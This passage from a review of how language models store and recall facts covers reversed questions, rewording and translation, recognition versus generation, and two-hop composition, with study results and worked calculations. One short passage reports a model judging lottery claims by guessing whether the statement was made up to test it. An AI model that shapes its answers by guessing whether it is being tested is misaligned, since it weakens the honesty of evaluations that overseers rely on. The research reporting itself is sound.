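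If the network had a general operation for reversing facts, the step from a fact's state to the state of its reverse might look similar for every fact, even if the two states were far apart. A linear probe was trained to tell these steps apart from steps between a fact and some other fact. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused reversals with steps to another fact about the same subject.

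This evidence is suggestive at most. The states come from just before the model answers, and the two questions have different answers, so the states should differ even if both questions drew on the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also note that a linear probe cannot rule out a more complex connection. In a further check, their models did not name the first entity when the second appeared in a statement with the wrong relation. The models had therefore learned more than an association between the two words, and the researchers accept that this behaviour could be called real generalisation.

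The editing results of Guo and colleagues are stronger evidence that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, because they come from changing the weights. If both directions depended on one stored entry, successfully editing the direct fact should also have changed the answer to the reverse question. But an edit may not resemble the way a model stores a fact during ordinary training. A better test would take facts that a large left-to-right model learned in both directions from web text, erase one direction, and check whether the other survives.

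To show that a model can store the two directions as one fact, researchers would need the opposite result, that damaging one direction also damages the other. They would also need a model that learns a new fact about ordinary names in one order, never has to predict the first entity from the second in any form, and still answers the reverse question. Wang and Sun come closest, with models that had one vector for each entity. Their experiment shows that transformers don't have to store the two directions separately, but no one has achieved the same result with names and ordinary next-token training.

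If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, some of the failures on reverse questions that Calderon and colleagues attribute to recall are storage failures. To fix those, a developer would need to add training text that gives the fact in the other order.

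## Changes of wording, language and task

A reverse question gives the model the part of a fact that comes last in the training text and asks for the part that comes first. A question can also keep the order of the training text but use different words, be in another language, or ask for something that follows from the fact instead of the fact itself.

### Wording

Early research suggested that models depended heavily on wording. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) used 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences covering 38 relations to ask for each fact in several ways. They measured consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings. Consistency was poor in every model they tested, though it varied widely between relations.

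Results on WikiProfile suggest the opposite. In its everyday questions, for example, the "three former members" of the band Friends Again become "the three guys". Calderon and colleagues compared these questions with ones close to Wikipedia's wording, in both directions and in open and multiple-choice form, for 13 models with thinking on and off. None of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

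The two studies measured different things. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings may get the same 70 facts right both times, or as few as 40 facts right in both. Calderon and colleagues compared only the pass rates, which are equal in both cases, while Elazar and colleagues would have found the model very inconsistent in the second case. Counting the facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other would show how far the results conflict.

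Consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that hasn't stored a fact has to guess, and its guess can easily change with the wording, so the early models may have been inconsistent partly because they had stored fewer facts. Larger models should be more consistent for that reason alone, but the smallest model in WikiProfile, Gemma 3 1B, can't be used to test this. It could retrieve only about 1% of the facts without thinking, so a change of wording had almost nothing to affect.

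The format may matter too. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extended the test to other languages, treats "was born in" and "is originally from" as paraphrases, although a person can be born in one city and come from another. A question usually makes the expected kind of answer clearer, and developers now train models on many questions. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), the original test limited these problems by using only relations with a single correct answer and a fixed list of possible answers.

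The everyday questions in WikiProfile still contain the names from the original questions. If the network looks up a fact from the name, both versions give it the same starting point. The null result therefore shows only that this kind of rewording doesn't make questions harder on average. It provides little evidence about questions that leave out the most helpful words, on which ShadowBench found lower accuracy.

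### Language

Translating a question usually also changes the names in it. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 2 model in Chinese for the capital of Canada. It answered "Toronto", although its middle layers pointed to Ottawa. The team built KLAR, a test of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, because the first token can be misleading. For example, the Chinese names for South America and Antarctica can start with the same token, and a small model gave the wrong continent for Antarctica's Vinson Massif.

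Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measure agreement between two languages as

consistency = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one.

If a model gets 60 facts right in English and 40 in Korean, with 30 of them in common, it gets 70 facts right in at least one language, and its consistency is 30/70, or 43%. Giving the same wrong answer in both languages doesn't count as consistent.

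*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, has 58,807 facts in 12 languages, 2,039 of which were kept for testing. The table shows the percentage of four-option questions that two models with 7 billion weights answered correctly. OLMo 2 was trained mainly on English, and Qwen 2.5 on a wider mix of languages.

| Model | English and eight other widely used languages | Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | Right in all 12 languages |
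|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 5.3 |

The alarming figures in the last column partly reflect facts that the models hadn't stored in any language, since a model that guesses will hardly ever be right 12 times in a row.

Poor translations can inflate gaps in performance between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found this in a set of maths problems, where models failed because "every second glass" had become "each additional glass" in German, which changed the question. Von Rad and colleagues checked every test question in every language, so mistranslation probably explains little of the gap in their data.

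### Where recall fails in another language

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through Llama 2's 32 layers, both in English and in the language of the question. Both versions become more probable from around layer 12. Around layer 28, the English word becomes less probable, while the word in the question's language keeps becoming more probable. The hidden states for the same question in different languages are also very similar in the middle layers. This similarity depends on the answer as well as the type of question, because it drops from layer 12 when the questions ask for the capitals of different countries.

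They conclude that the model finds the answer in a form largely independent of the question's language, then converts it into that language near the end of its computation. When a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the error comes mainly from this conversion.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that a minority of errors came from failing to convert the correct English answer into the language of the question. They tested a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on 2,862 facts in six languages, and it got 21.3% right. In 21.7% of the wrong cases, the correct English answer had ranked first in the middle layers.

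Wang and colleagues looked at facts that the model gave correctly in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including those about facts the model may never have stored. The 78.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often the model fails to retrieve a stored fact because the question isn't in English.

But many of those facts must have been stored, because Lu and colleagues recovered some of them without adding any information about individual facts. They averaged the model's hidden states over prompts asking for a translation, subtracted the average over prompts asking for a fact, and added the resulting vector to the state at the last token. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly from 39.6% to 67.7%. They made a second vector from prompts with worked examples, to strengthen the retrieval of the fact. Together, the two vectors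 raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Some of this gain may come from better guesses, since a model that recognises that a question is about religion, for example, has few common answers to choose from.

Other failures start with the name in the question. Liu and colleagues asked 12 models to translate the names of each fact's subject and object, then compared the results with the models' consistency across 136 pairs of languages. Each model was more consistent between two languages when it translated subject names well between them, with correlations above 0.7. This could just mean that a model handles some languages better overall. Stronger evidence is that accuracy and consistency rose substantially when the researchers put the subject's English name into the foreign-language question, especially for models trained mainly on English.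 *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) keeps the question in one language and changes only the script of the two names in it. It found that the result was strongly sensitive to the middle-layer states at the second name, well before any conversion at the end.

A model can sometimes recall a fact in another language but not in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a model that correctly answers in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but fails in English and Swahili. If the model kept all its facts in one store centred on English, the question should have been easiest in English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text largely explains whether a model recalls it. The paper contrasts this with bilingual people, who remember something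 better in the language they learned it in but can usually answer in the other too.

Training can narrow the gap, but the best method depends on the model. Von Rad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and OLMo on multiple-choice questions in all 12 languages, then tested them on KLAR's open questions. Qwen's consistency improved most when it was trained to give the same answer matching probabilities in each language. This raised the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages by 6.5 points but lowered its score on open questions by 0.6 points. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for being right in every language raised Qwen's open-question score by 9.4 points, and by 8.2 points in languages left out of training. OLMo's open-question score rose most, by 11.8 points, with a method that uses its English answers as the standard for the other languages.

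When the researchers first continued pre-training on about 235 million tokens of mostly translated talks, scores on open questions fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen.

All of these models have 13 billion weights or fewer. Larger models have trained on more text in most languages, so their gaps may be smaller.

### Asking for part of a fact

A question can also be about something that the training text never states on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on their invented biographies, using models that could answer ordinary questions about birth dates almost perfectly. Some of these models could give Anya Briar Forger's full birth date but not her birth year.

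The likely reason is that every biography gives dates in the American format, so "1996" always comes after the month and day. Training therefore teaches the model to predict the year from the name together with "October 2", but a question about the year contains only the name.

The same happened with employers. In one version of the data, the company always came before the city of its headquarters, which depends only on the company. The model could name Anya's company and then the city almost perfectly, but did much worse when asked for the city first. It had apparently learned to infer the city from the company, such as Menlo Park from Meta, rather than from the person's name.

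### Classifying and comparing stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model to answer questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" about some people and tested it on others. To answer immediately, the model has to retrieve her birth month, October, and work out that it is even before it writes its first token. If it writes "October" first, it only has to retrieve the month, which it can do. It can then use the written word to work out that the month is even.

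The researchers tested how much depends on this first step. When they trained on questions about 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified a correct month correctly, and guessed after writing a wrong one, its accuracy would be

0.910 + (1 − 0.910) × 0.5 = 0.955, or 95.5%.

The measured accuracy was 94.2%, so classifying the month was almost free once the model had written it.

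In the comparison tasks, the model had to decide which of two people was born in a later month or had studied a "luckier" major. The researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary luck score from 0 to 99, with Communications at 28 and Music at 99. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without the relevant months or majors written first.

| Question | People in the training questions | Guessing | Straight answer | Attribute written first |
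|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Later birth month? | 10,000 | 54.2 | 65.4 | 87.7 |
| Later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| Difference in luck? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The model can learn to answer some of these questions directly, but it needs far more examples than sorting 12 months into odd and even seems to require. Training on a mixture of straight answers and answers with the month written first helped only a little. With 10,000 people, it raised the accuracy of straight answers from 75.9% to 80.3%.

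The models had much less trouble giving the same information under another name. With 10,000 people, direct answers were right 91.6% of the time when the question asked for the birth month as a number. With 50,000 people, the model gave the exact luck score of a person's major 91.7% of the time, but it gave the remainder after dividing that score by five correctly only 31.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So it is easier to learn one new label for each stored answer than a rule that groups many answers together, even though there are fewer groups than labels.

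### Larger and later models

In a larger version of the experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li used 5 million people and a model several times the size. After training on 2.5 million of these people, the model picked the luckier major 69.7% of the time when it answered directly and 94.4% when it wrote the majors first. They describe 69.7% as barely better than guessing, which understates it, but the improvement is small for 50 times as many training examples. When asked for the difference between two luck scores, the model was still right only 1.2% of the time without writing the majors first, compared with 78.9% when it did.

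They also tested GPT-4 in 2023, on people whose birth dates it could give correctly about 99% of the time. When told to answer only yes or no, it judged which of two people was born earlier with 71.1% accuracy for people born between 1900 and 1950, but 52.3%, no better than guessing, for those born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers suspect that the training data contained fewer relevant examples for the second group. But dates within a single decade are also closer together, so a model using only approximate dates would do worse on them.

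GPT-4 could tell without writing anything down whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even, so its difficulty was in applying a simple operation to a fact it had to retrieve from its weights. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made mistakes on individual questions like this, such as whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. These examples don't show how today's models would do if told to answer immediately. With thinking on, a model can state a birth date before comparing it with another.

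Prompting alone may not be enough to make the written step work. In the biography experiments, the step worked in models that had practised it during fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference in recall on WikiProfile. Models trained to think before answering were more consistently correct when they did so, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt made the Gemma 3 models more likely to find the right answer at least once but less likely to repeat it reliably.

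### Which changes matter

How large a change in wording seems to a human reader is a poor guide to its effect on a model. A casual rewrite may replace most of the words in a question, but the model can still look up the fact in the same way if the rewrite keeps the names and asks for the same object. Replacing "birth date" with "birth year" changes only one word, but it can make a stored fact unretrievable if the model learned to produce the year only after the month and day.

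Translation changes both the name the model starts from and the word it has to produce, so using the English name in the question helps with some errors and better conversion of the answer into the other language helps with others. Classification and comparison leave the lookup of the fact intact but add a step after it. If the model writes down the retrieved attribute first, that step becomes an ordinary question about text already in its context.

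## Recognising a fact and producing it

A model may fail to answer "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" but still say yes when asked whether the band played it at the Boardwalk. The first question tests generation, because the model has to supply the name itself. The yes-or-no question tests recognition, as does a multiple-choice question that lists the Boardwalk among its options. Models can often recognise answers they can't produce, as the multiple-choice results on reversed facts showed. But a model can pass a recognition test by luck, and it can fail a generation test for reasons that have little to do with the fact, so the raw scores exaggerate the difference between the two abilities.

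### Putting the two scores on one scale

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define a score for each ability. The generation score is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. For recognition, they imagine a user who proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct. If a is the share of proposals that are false, then

recognition = (1 − a) × p(accepts a true proposal) + a × p(rejects a false proposal).

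Suppose that a is 0.1, so nine proposals in ten are true. A model that always says yes accepts every true proposal, rejects no false ones and scores 0.9 without using any facts. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the best score that a model could get by always giving the same answer:

corrected recognition = recognition − max(a, 1 − a).

The always-yes model now scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A model that accepts 95% of true proposals and rejects 60% of false ones has a raw score of 0.915 but a corrected score of only 0.015. If half the proposals were false, its corrected score would be 0.275, so its judgments are more useful to users who are often wrong.

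The corrected score still can't be compared directly with the generation score. A perfect model gets 1 for generation, but its corrected recognition score is only 0.1 when a is 0.1, and 0.5 when a is 0.5. If we divide the corrected score by this maximum, a constant answer scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. This matches generation, where a blind guess scores close to 0 because it is almost never right.

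Recognition scores also depend on the false answers, known as distractors. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model can reject "Banana" if it has learned only that capitals are cities. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used an easy test, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the right name and a random wrong one. All the models gave the right name the higher probability at least 50% of the time, though some small ones almost never produced it when asked for the author of a book or the founder of a company. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' weights favour the right name, but guessing would also score 50%, so the lowest scores are no evidence of that.

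Generation tests can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about medicine, then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On one group of facts, the share of generated answers that were exactly right fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed.

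The large apparent gap between recognition and generation may partly reflect the length or format of the model's answers. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, and found that length or format was the problem in 77.3% of them. When they put four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. A fair comparison therefore needs a grader that accepts a right answer in any form, as well as plausible distractors and a correction for guessing.

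### Learning, forgetting and updating

To control what the models had trained on, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and fine-tuned eight models on them: a small and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models never trained on the test questions, and they reasoned in writing before they answered.

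The researchers tested recognition and generation after every pass through the sentences. In all eight models, recognition improved first. At some points a model could judge proposals far better than chance but produced almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but the smallest Phi-4 still had one at the end. The training loss fell smoothly while the gap opened and closed, so the gap could not be detected from the loss.

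The models then trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and settled well above zero, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, but recognition held up even as the loss kept rising. A developer who checks only generation could therefore conclude that later training had erased a fact the model still recognises.

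In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact in all ten paraphrases and continued training. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They explain that the new sentences never state that the old answer is false, so training never pushes the model to reject it. Real updates are often similar. An article about a new prime minister seldom adds that the previous one has left office, and the older articles remain on the web.

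A model that accepts both Hoibalbali and its replacement is not always mistaken, because a disease can have two cures. The two answers conflict only if the question implies that there is just one. Accepting both is more worrying for a relation such as holding an office, where the old and new answers cannot both be right.

### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They couldn't control the models' training data, so they chose facts from 2002 to 2024 that the web covers to different degrees: daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each fact, they asked the model to produce the figure and, separately, to judge the true figure and a false one. They made the false figures by moving index values by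 up to 2%, changing game scores by 1 to 10 points, or altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

The models could neither recognise nor produce many of the oldest and least covered facts. For better-covered facts they could often recognise the figure but not produce it, and for the best-covered ones they could do both. They reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. This fits the order in which the small models learned the invented facts, although a fact's year and type are only rough measures of how often its figure appeared in training.

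For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim independently, it accepts only the right one in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. Asking the model to judge the two claims therefore settles the dispute more often than asking it for the score.

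The gap looks very different when averaged over all three kinds of fact. Half of the proposals were false, so the rescaled score is 2 × (recognition − 0.5).

| Model | Generation | Recognition, raw | Recognition, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
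| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Each model's rescaled recognition score is within 0.04 of its generation score, except for GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than guessing. A model would get almost the same results if it correctly judged every fact it could produce and guessed on the rest. Davidson and colleagues report a wider gap between recognition and generation in smaller models, but they used raw scores. The raw gap has to widen as generation gets worse, because guessing earns half a point on average for each fact the model can't produce.

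The gap for the 2013 games remains after rescaling, at 0.68 for recognition against 0.50 for generation. If the averages are still equal, GPT 5.4 must do slightly worse at recognition than at generation on some other facts. Among facts with a middle range of coverage, today's commercial models recognise many that they can't produce, but this isn't true of facts in general.

Raising the models' thinking effort from low to medium didn't change their generation scores. GPT 5.4 became more inclined to say yes, accepting 90% of true figures instead of 82% but rejecting 61% of false ones instead of 64%. This doesn't contradict the improvement that Calderon and colleagues found, because they compared thinking off with thinking on.

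To look for the effect of updates, the researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected these songs less often than songs picked at random from the top ten, and they made the most mistakes with songs from the week before or after. This is weaker evidence of a multi-verse state than the result with invented facts, because each chart remains true of its own week and the models may simply confuse the dates.

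### Models judging their own answers

Many methods for improving language models assume that a model judges answers better than it produces them. For example, a developer may have a model write several answers and then choose the best one. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this choice helps. They sampled several answers to each question from a model. The generation score was the accuracy of one of these answers picked at random, and the recognition score was the accuracy of the one the model chose. Both scores drew on the same answers, so neither had a built-in advantage.

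In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's own choice was not significantly better than a random pick. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.9% for generation and 80.1% for its own choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 67.1% to 69.2%, one of the two significant gains. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. These models are old, but the test results are still useful to weigh against those of Davidson and colleagues.

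The choice of wrong options helps reconcile the two sets of results. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, these are the model's own mistakes, which are the wrong answers it rates most plausible. If the model is confident in a false answer, it will probably both produce it and choose it. When the researchers replaced the wrong options on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions, recognition was far more accurate than generation.

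The test also makes it hard to detect an advantage for recognition. A confident model may give the same answer every time, which leaves it no alternatives to choose from. If none of its answers is right, it can't choose correctly even if it would recognise the right one. Jiang and colleagues also treated "recognition is no better" as the assumption to disprove, so a small gain may be real even if it wasn't enough for them to reject that assumption.

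The researchers suspected that next-token training contributes to the result, because it gives a model practice in producing text but not in judging it. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, two Google models trained partly or wholly by filling in missing text, improved by 5.8 and 4.2 points when they chose among their own TriviaQA answers. But their training data also differed from that of the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

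### Whether the two scores should rise together

Another way to compare the abilities is to check whether a model agrees with itself. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) used a simple version of this check, in which a model answers a question and then judges its own answer. Researchers in this field call the two roles the generator and the validator. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, object that this check covers only the answers a model is most likely to give. Their own measure also includes less likely answers. For each candidate answer, they compute two scores, called log-odds:

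generator score = log [p(answer) / (1 − p(answer))]

validator score = log [p(yes) / p(no)].

The generator score uses only the first token of the answer. The two scores are then correlated over many questions and candidates. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, the scores can disagree. When asked whether a poodle is a mammal, the model gives yes a higher probability than no, but it gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the completion of "A poodle is a kind of". It also ranks "fruit" as the most probable word after "Olives are a kind of", but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between the scores was 0.76 on such category questions, but only 0.19 on the correct answers to TriviaQA questions.

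The RankAlign method trains the model to rank answers in the same order in both roles. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, checks which answer the generator gives a higher probability, and trains the validator to give that answer a higher probability of "yes". This raised the correlation by an average of 0.32 across models and tasks. But on TriviaQA, while the correlation for Gemma 2 rose from 0.19 to 0.57, the share of right answers it accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. Gemma 2 also became much worse at producing the answers, as the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 when the model always ranks it first, dropped from 0.53 to 0.10. The two Llama models did not have such a loss in generation.

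Some of the same researchers later argued in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the two scores shouldn't always correlate. In one of their examples, a question describes a heart attack and asks for its name. Both "heart attack" and the medical term, "myocardial infarction", are correct, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will usually give the more common one. Similarly, a model asked to name one of the seven noble gases will say helium far more often than oganesson. The generator has to divide its probability among all the right answers, while the validator can give each of them a probability close to 1.

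Their solution is to compare how often a model gives an answer when asked for a right one and when asked for a wrong one. They imagine an ideal model that never gives an answer it believes to be unsuitable. If b is its confidence that an answer is right, s is how often it picks that answer when it believes it is right and has been asked for a right one, and s′ is the matching figure for wrong answers, then

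p(answer when asked for a right one) = b × s

p(answer when asked for a wrong one) = (1 − b) × s′.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

b / (1 − b) = p(asked for a right one) / p(asked for a wrong one) × s′ / s.

The researchers assume that s and s′ are about equal, since both depend mainly on how common the answer is. Suppose the model is 90% sure that helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and that s and s′ are 0.4 for helium and 0.01 for oganesson. When asked for a correct answer, it names helium with a probability of 0.36 and oganesson with a probability of 0.009, a fortyfold difference. When asked for a wrong answer, it names them with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.001. For both gases, the first probability is nine times the second, which matches the odds of 0.9 to 0.1 that a consistent validator would give.

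Real models are not ideal in this way, and nobody can measure s and s′ directly. Still, when the researchers asked a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights for members of various categories, correcting for how common the answers were raised the correlation from 0.32 to about 0.5 without any training, so part of the disagreement came from the way it was measured. Training on the corrected score, a method called FLORA, worked better than RankAlign on most tests of coding and following instructions, but about equally well on the category questions, which are the closest to factual recall. The researchers did not test whether the training changes the answer a model gives first.

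A question with one right answer, such as where Oasis played its first gig, avoids the problem of several correct answers. But word frequency still affects comparisons of scores across questions, because a model may give a common name a higher probability than a rare one even if it is equally confident in both facts.

### What a correct "yes" can rest on

One explanation for why recognition should be easier is that it has fewer possible answers. A yes-or-no answer is a choice between two words, while producing a name means choosing each token from the whole vocabulary. A model that gets each token of a four-token name right 80% of the time produces the full name about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Guessing is also more likely to succeed with only two possible answers, which accounts for nearly all of the average gap between recognition and production in the commercial models. But guessing can't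 explain why small models judged invented facts far better than chance before they could produce them.

Elimination is another possible explanation. A model that can use other facts to rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the remaining two. When Jiang and colleagues used right answers to other questions as distractors, the model could probably reject many of them as the wrong kind of thing, such as a place when the question asked for a person. But the model can't eliminate listed options in the yes-or-no questions of Davidson and colleagues, because each question proposes only one answer.

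A model may also accept an answer because the words are familiar. Davidson and colleagues partly tested this by asking whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria. The models' accuracy on these questions hardly changed during training, so they were not accepting every claim that contained a familiar invented name. But they may have learned only that "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" appear together, not that one cures the other. This would also explain why they accept both answers after an update, since both have appeared alongside the disease. One could test this by asking whether Hoibalbali causes Blue Striped Axzazari. A model that had learned only the association would tend to say yes.

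A model's judgment of a statement sometimes depends on guesses about the test. When shown a statement of the winning lottery numbers for a date in 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted them because it reasoned that such statements usually come from accurate data. In another case, it rejected the numbers because it reasoned that they were probably made up to test it. A right answer reached this way is not evidence that the model has stored anything about the draw.

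### Whether recognition shows that a fact is stored

The argument for counting recognition as evidence of storage is that a model can't work out from general knowledge that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. If it reliably accepts this claim and rejects equally plausible alternatives, its weights must hold something about the fact. Psychologists draw a similar conclusion about people. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' multiple-choice results to the "feeling of knowing", in which people can't recall an answer but correctly predict that they will recognise it. The researchers don't claim that the underlying processes are the same.

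One correct yes-or-no judgment is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, because the answer reveals at most one bit of information. Picking the Boardwalk from 10,000 possible venues takes about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). A model that has learned only that Oasis played its first gig in Manchester could reject most of those venues, so it would pass many recognition tests without having stored the name of the club. Tests that use false figures for share prices and games have a similar weakness, because a model that remembers the approximate figure may be able to reject some of the false ones.

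More demanding tests can close this gap. A model that accepted the Boardwalk and rejected every other venue on the list would show that its weights identify the club exactly, even if it never produced the name. The probe in *Inside-Out* came closer to this test by ranking the right answer against the model's own wrong ones. Giving the model help that doesn't include the answer can also show whether it has stored a fact. Chen and colleagues' worked examples brought back most of the missing TriviaQA answers, so the model must have stored those facts. In Davidson and colleagues' acquisition experiment, however, the models began to produce the invented facts only after more training on the same sentences. Recognition there may have been an early stage of learning, in which the weights held enough to judge a proposed name but not yet enough to produce it.

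## Two-hop questions whose separate facts are known

A model can give two facts correctly and still fail a question that needs both. For example, the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" needs the facts that the singer is Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge entity, and that his mother is Lula. A model that completes the prompt without first writing the singer's name performs latent composition.

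### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022, when they tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model misses among those whose two single facts it gives correctly. If a chain is the pair of facts behind one two-hop question, then

gap = chains with both facts right and the two-hop answer wrong / chains with both facts right.

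Suppose a model answers questions about 200 chains, with these invented results:

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| At least one single fact wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The gap is 60/150, or 40%. The model's overall accuracy on the two-hop questions is 100/200, or 50%, but this figure doesn't separate failures to combine facts from failures to state them.

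The model also answered ten two-hop questions correctly without being able to give one of the facts. It may have retrieved the fact this time after missing it in the single question, but it may also have guessed. If guesses succeed on 20% of the chains that the model can't compose, and c is the share that it really composes, then for the 150 chains

c + (1 − c) × 0.2 = 0.6,

which gives c = 0.5. The model would then have composed only half of these chains, and the true gap would be 50%. Even this correction may be too small, because chains with two well-known facts probably involve famous people and places, which are easier to guess about.

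Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models, because these models improved faster on single questions than on two-hop ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap shrank somewhat with size in newer models. It fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% in the one with 405 billion, and from 74% in the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights to 49% in the one with 32 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the largest Llama model did no better than the one with 70 billion weights.

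Only two of the four tasks behind these figures require facts about the world, namely the capital of the country a park is in and the birth year of a book's author. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for twice the sum of a number and 100. The model has to work out each task from ten example pairs, such as a book title and a year, without a question in ordinary language. Some of its errors may therefore come from misunderstanding the task.

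Small models also show a large gap on ordinary questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of 20 chains on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. The models correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each separate hop, but only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions in their first wording. They typically gave the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, apparently because they retrieved the first fact and then stopped.

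### Right answers that need no composition

Two-hop questions test composition only if the model can't answer them in an easier way. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But a model could also give this answer just because Johansson is American, without retrieving the year. To catch such guesses, researchers can remove the words about the Olympics and the year and check whether the model still names the same country.

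A model may also have seen the first and last entities together in its training text. One of the 20 chains in the small-model test goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Many web pages mention the tower and Paris together, so a model could answer "Paris" without using France, even if it had no way of combining the two facts. The models' 11 or 12 correct answers may therefore overstate how often they combined facts.

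Common answers can also inflate scores. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's chains leads from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States to Washington, D.C. If most of the parks in a test were American, a model that always answered "Washington" would score well. A fair test needs varied answers, or at least a comparison with the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Repeating one answer works less well on chains that end in a birth year, but the year can still be easy to guess approximately.

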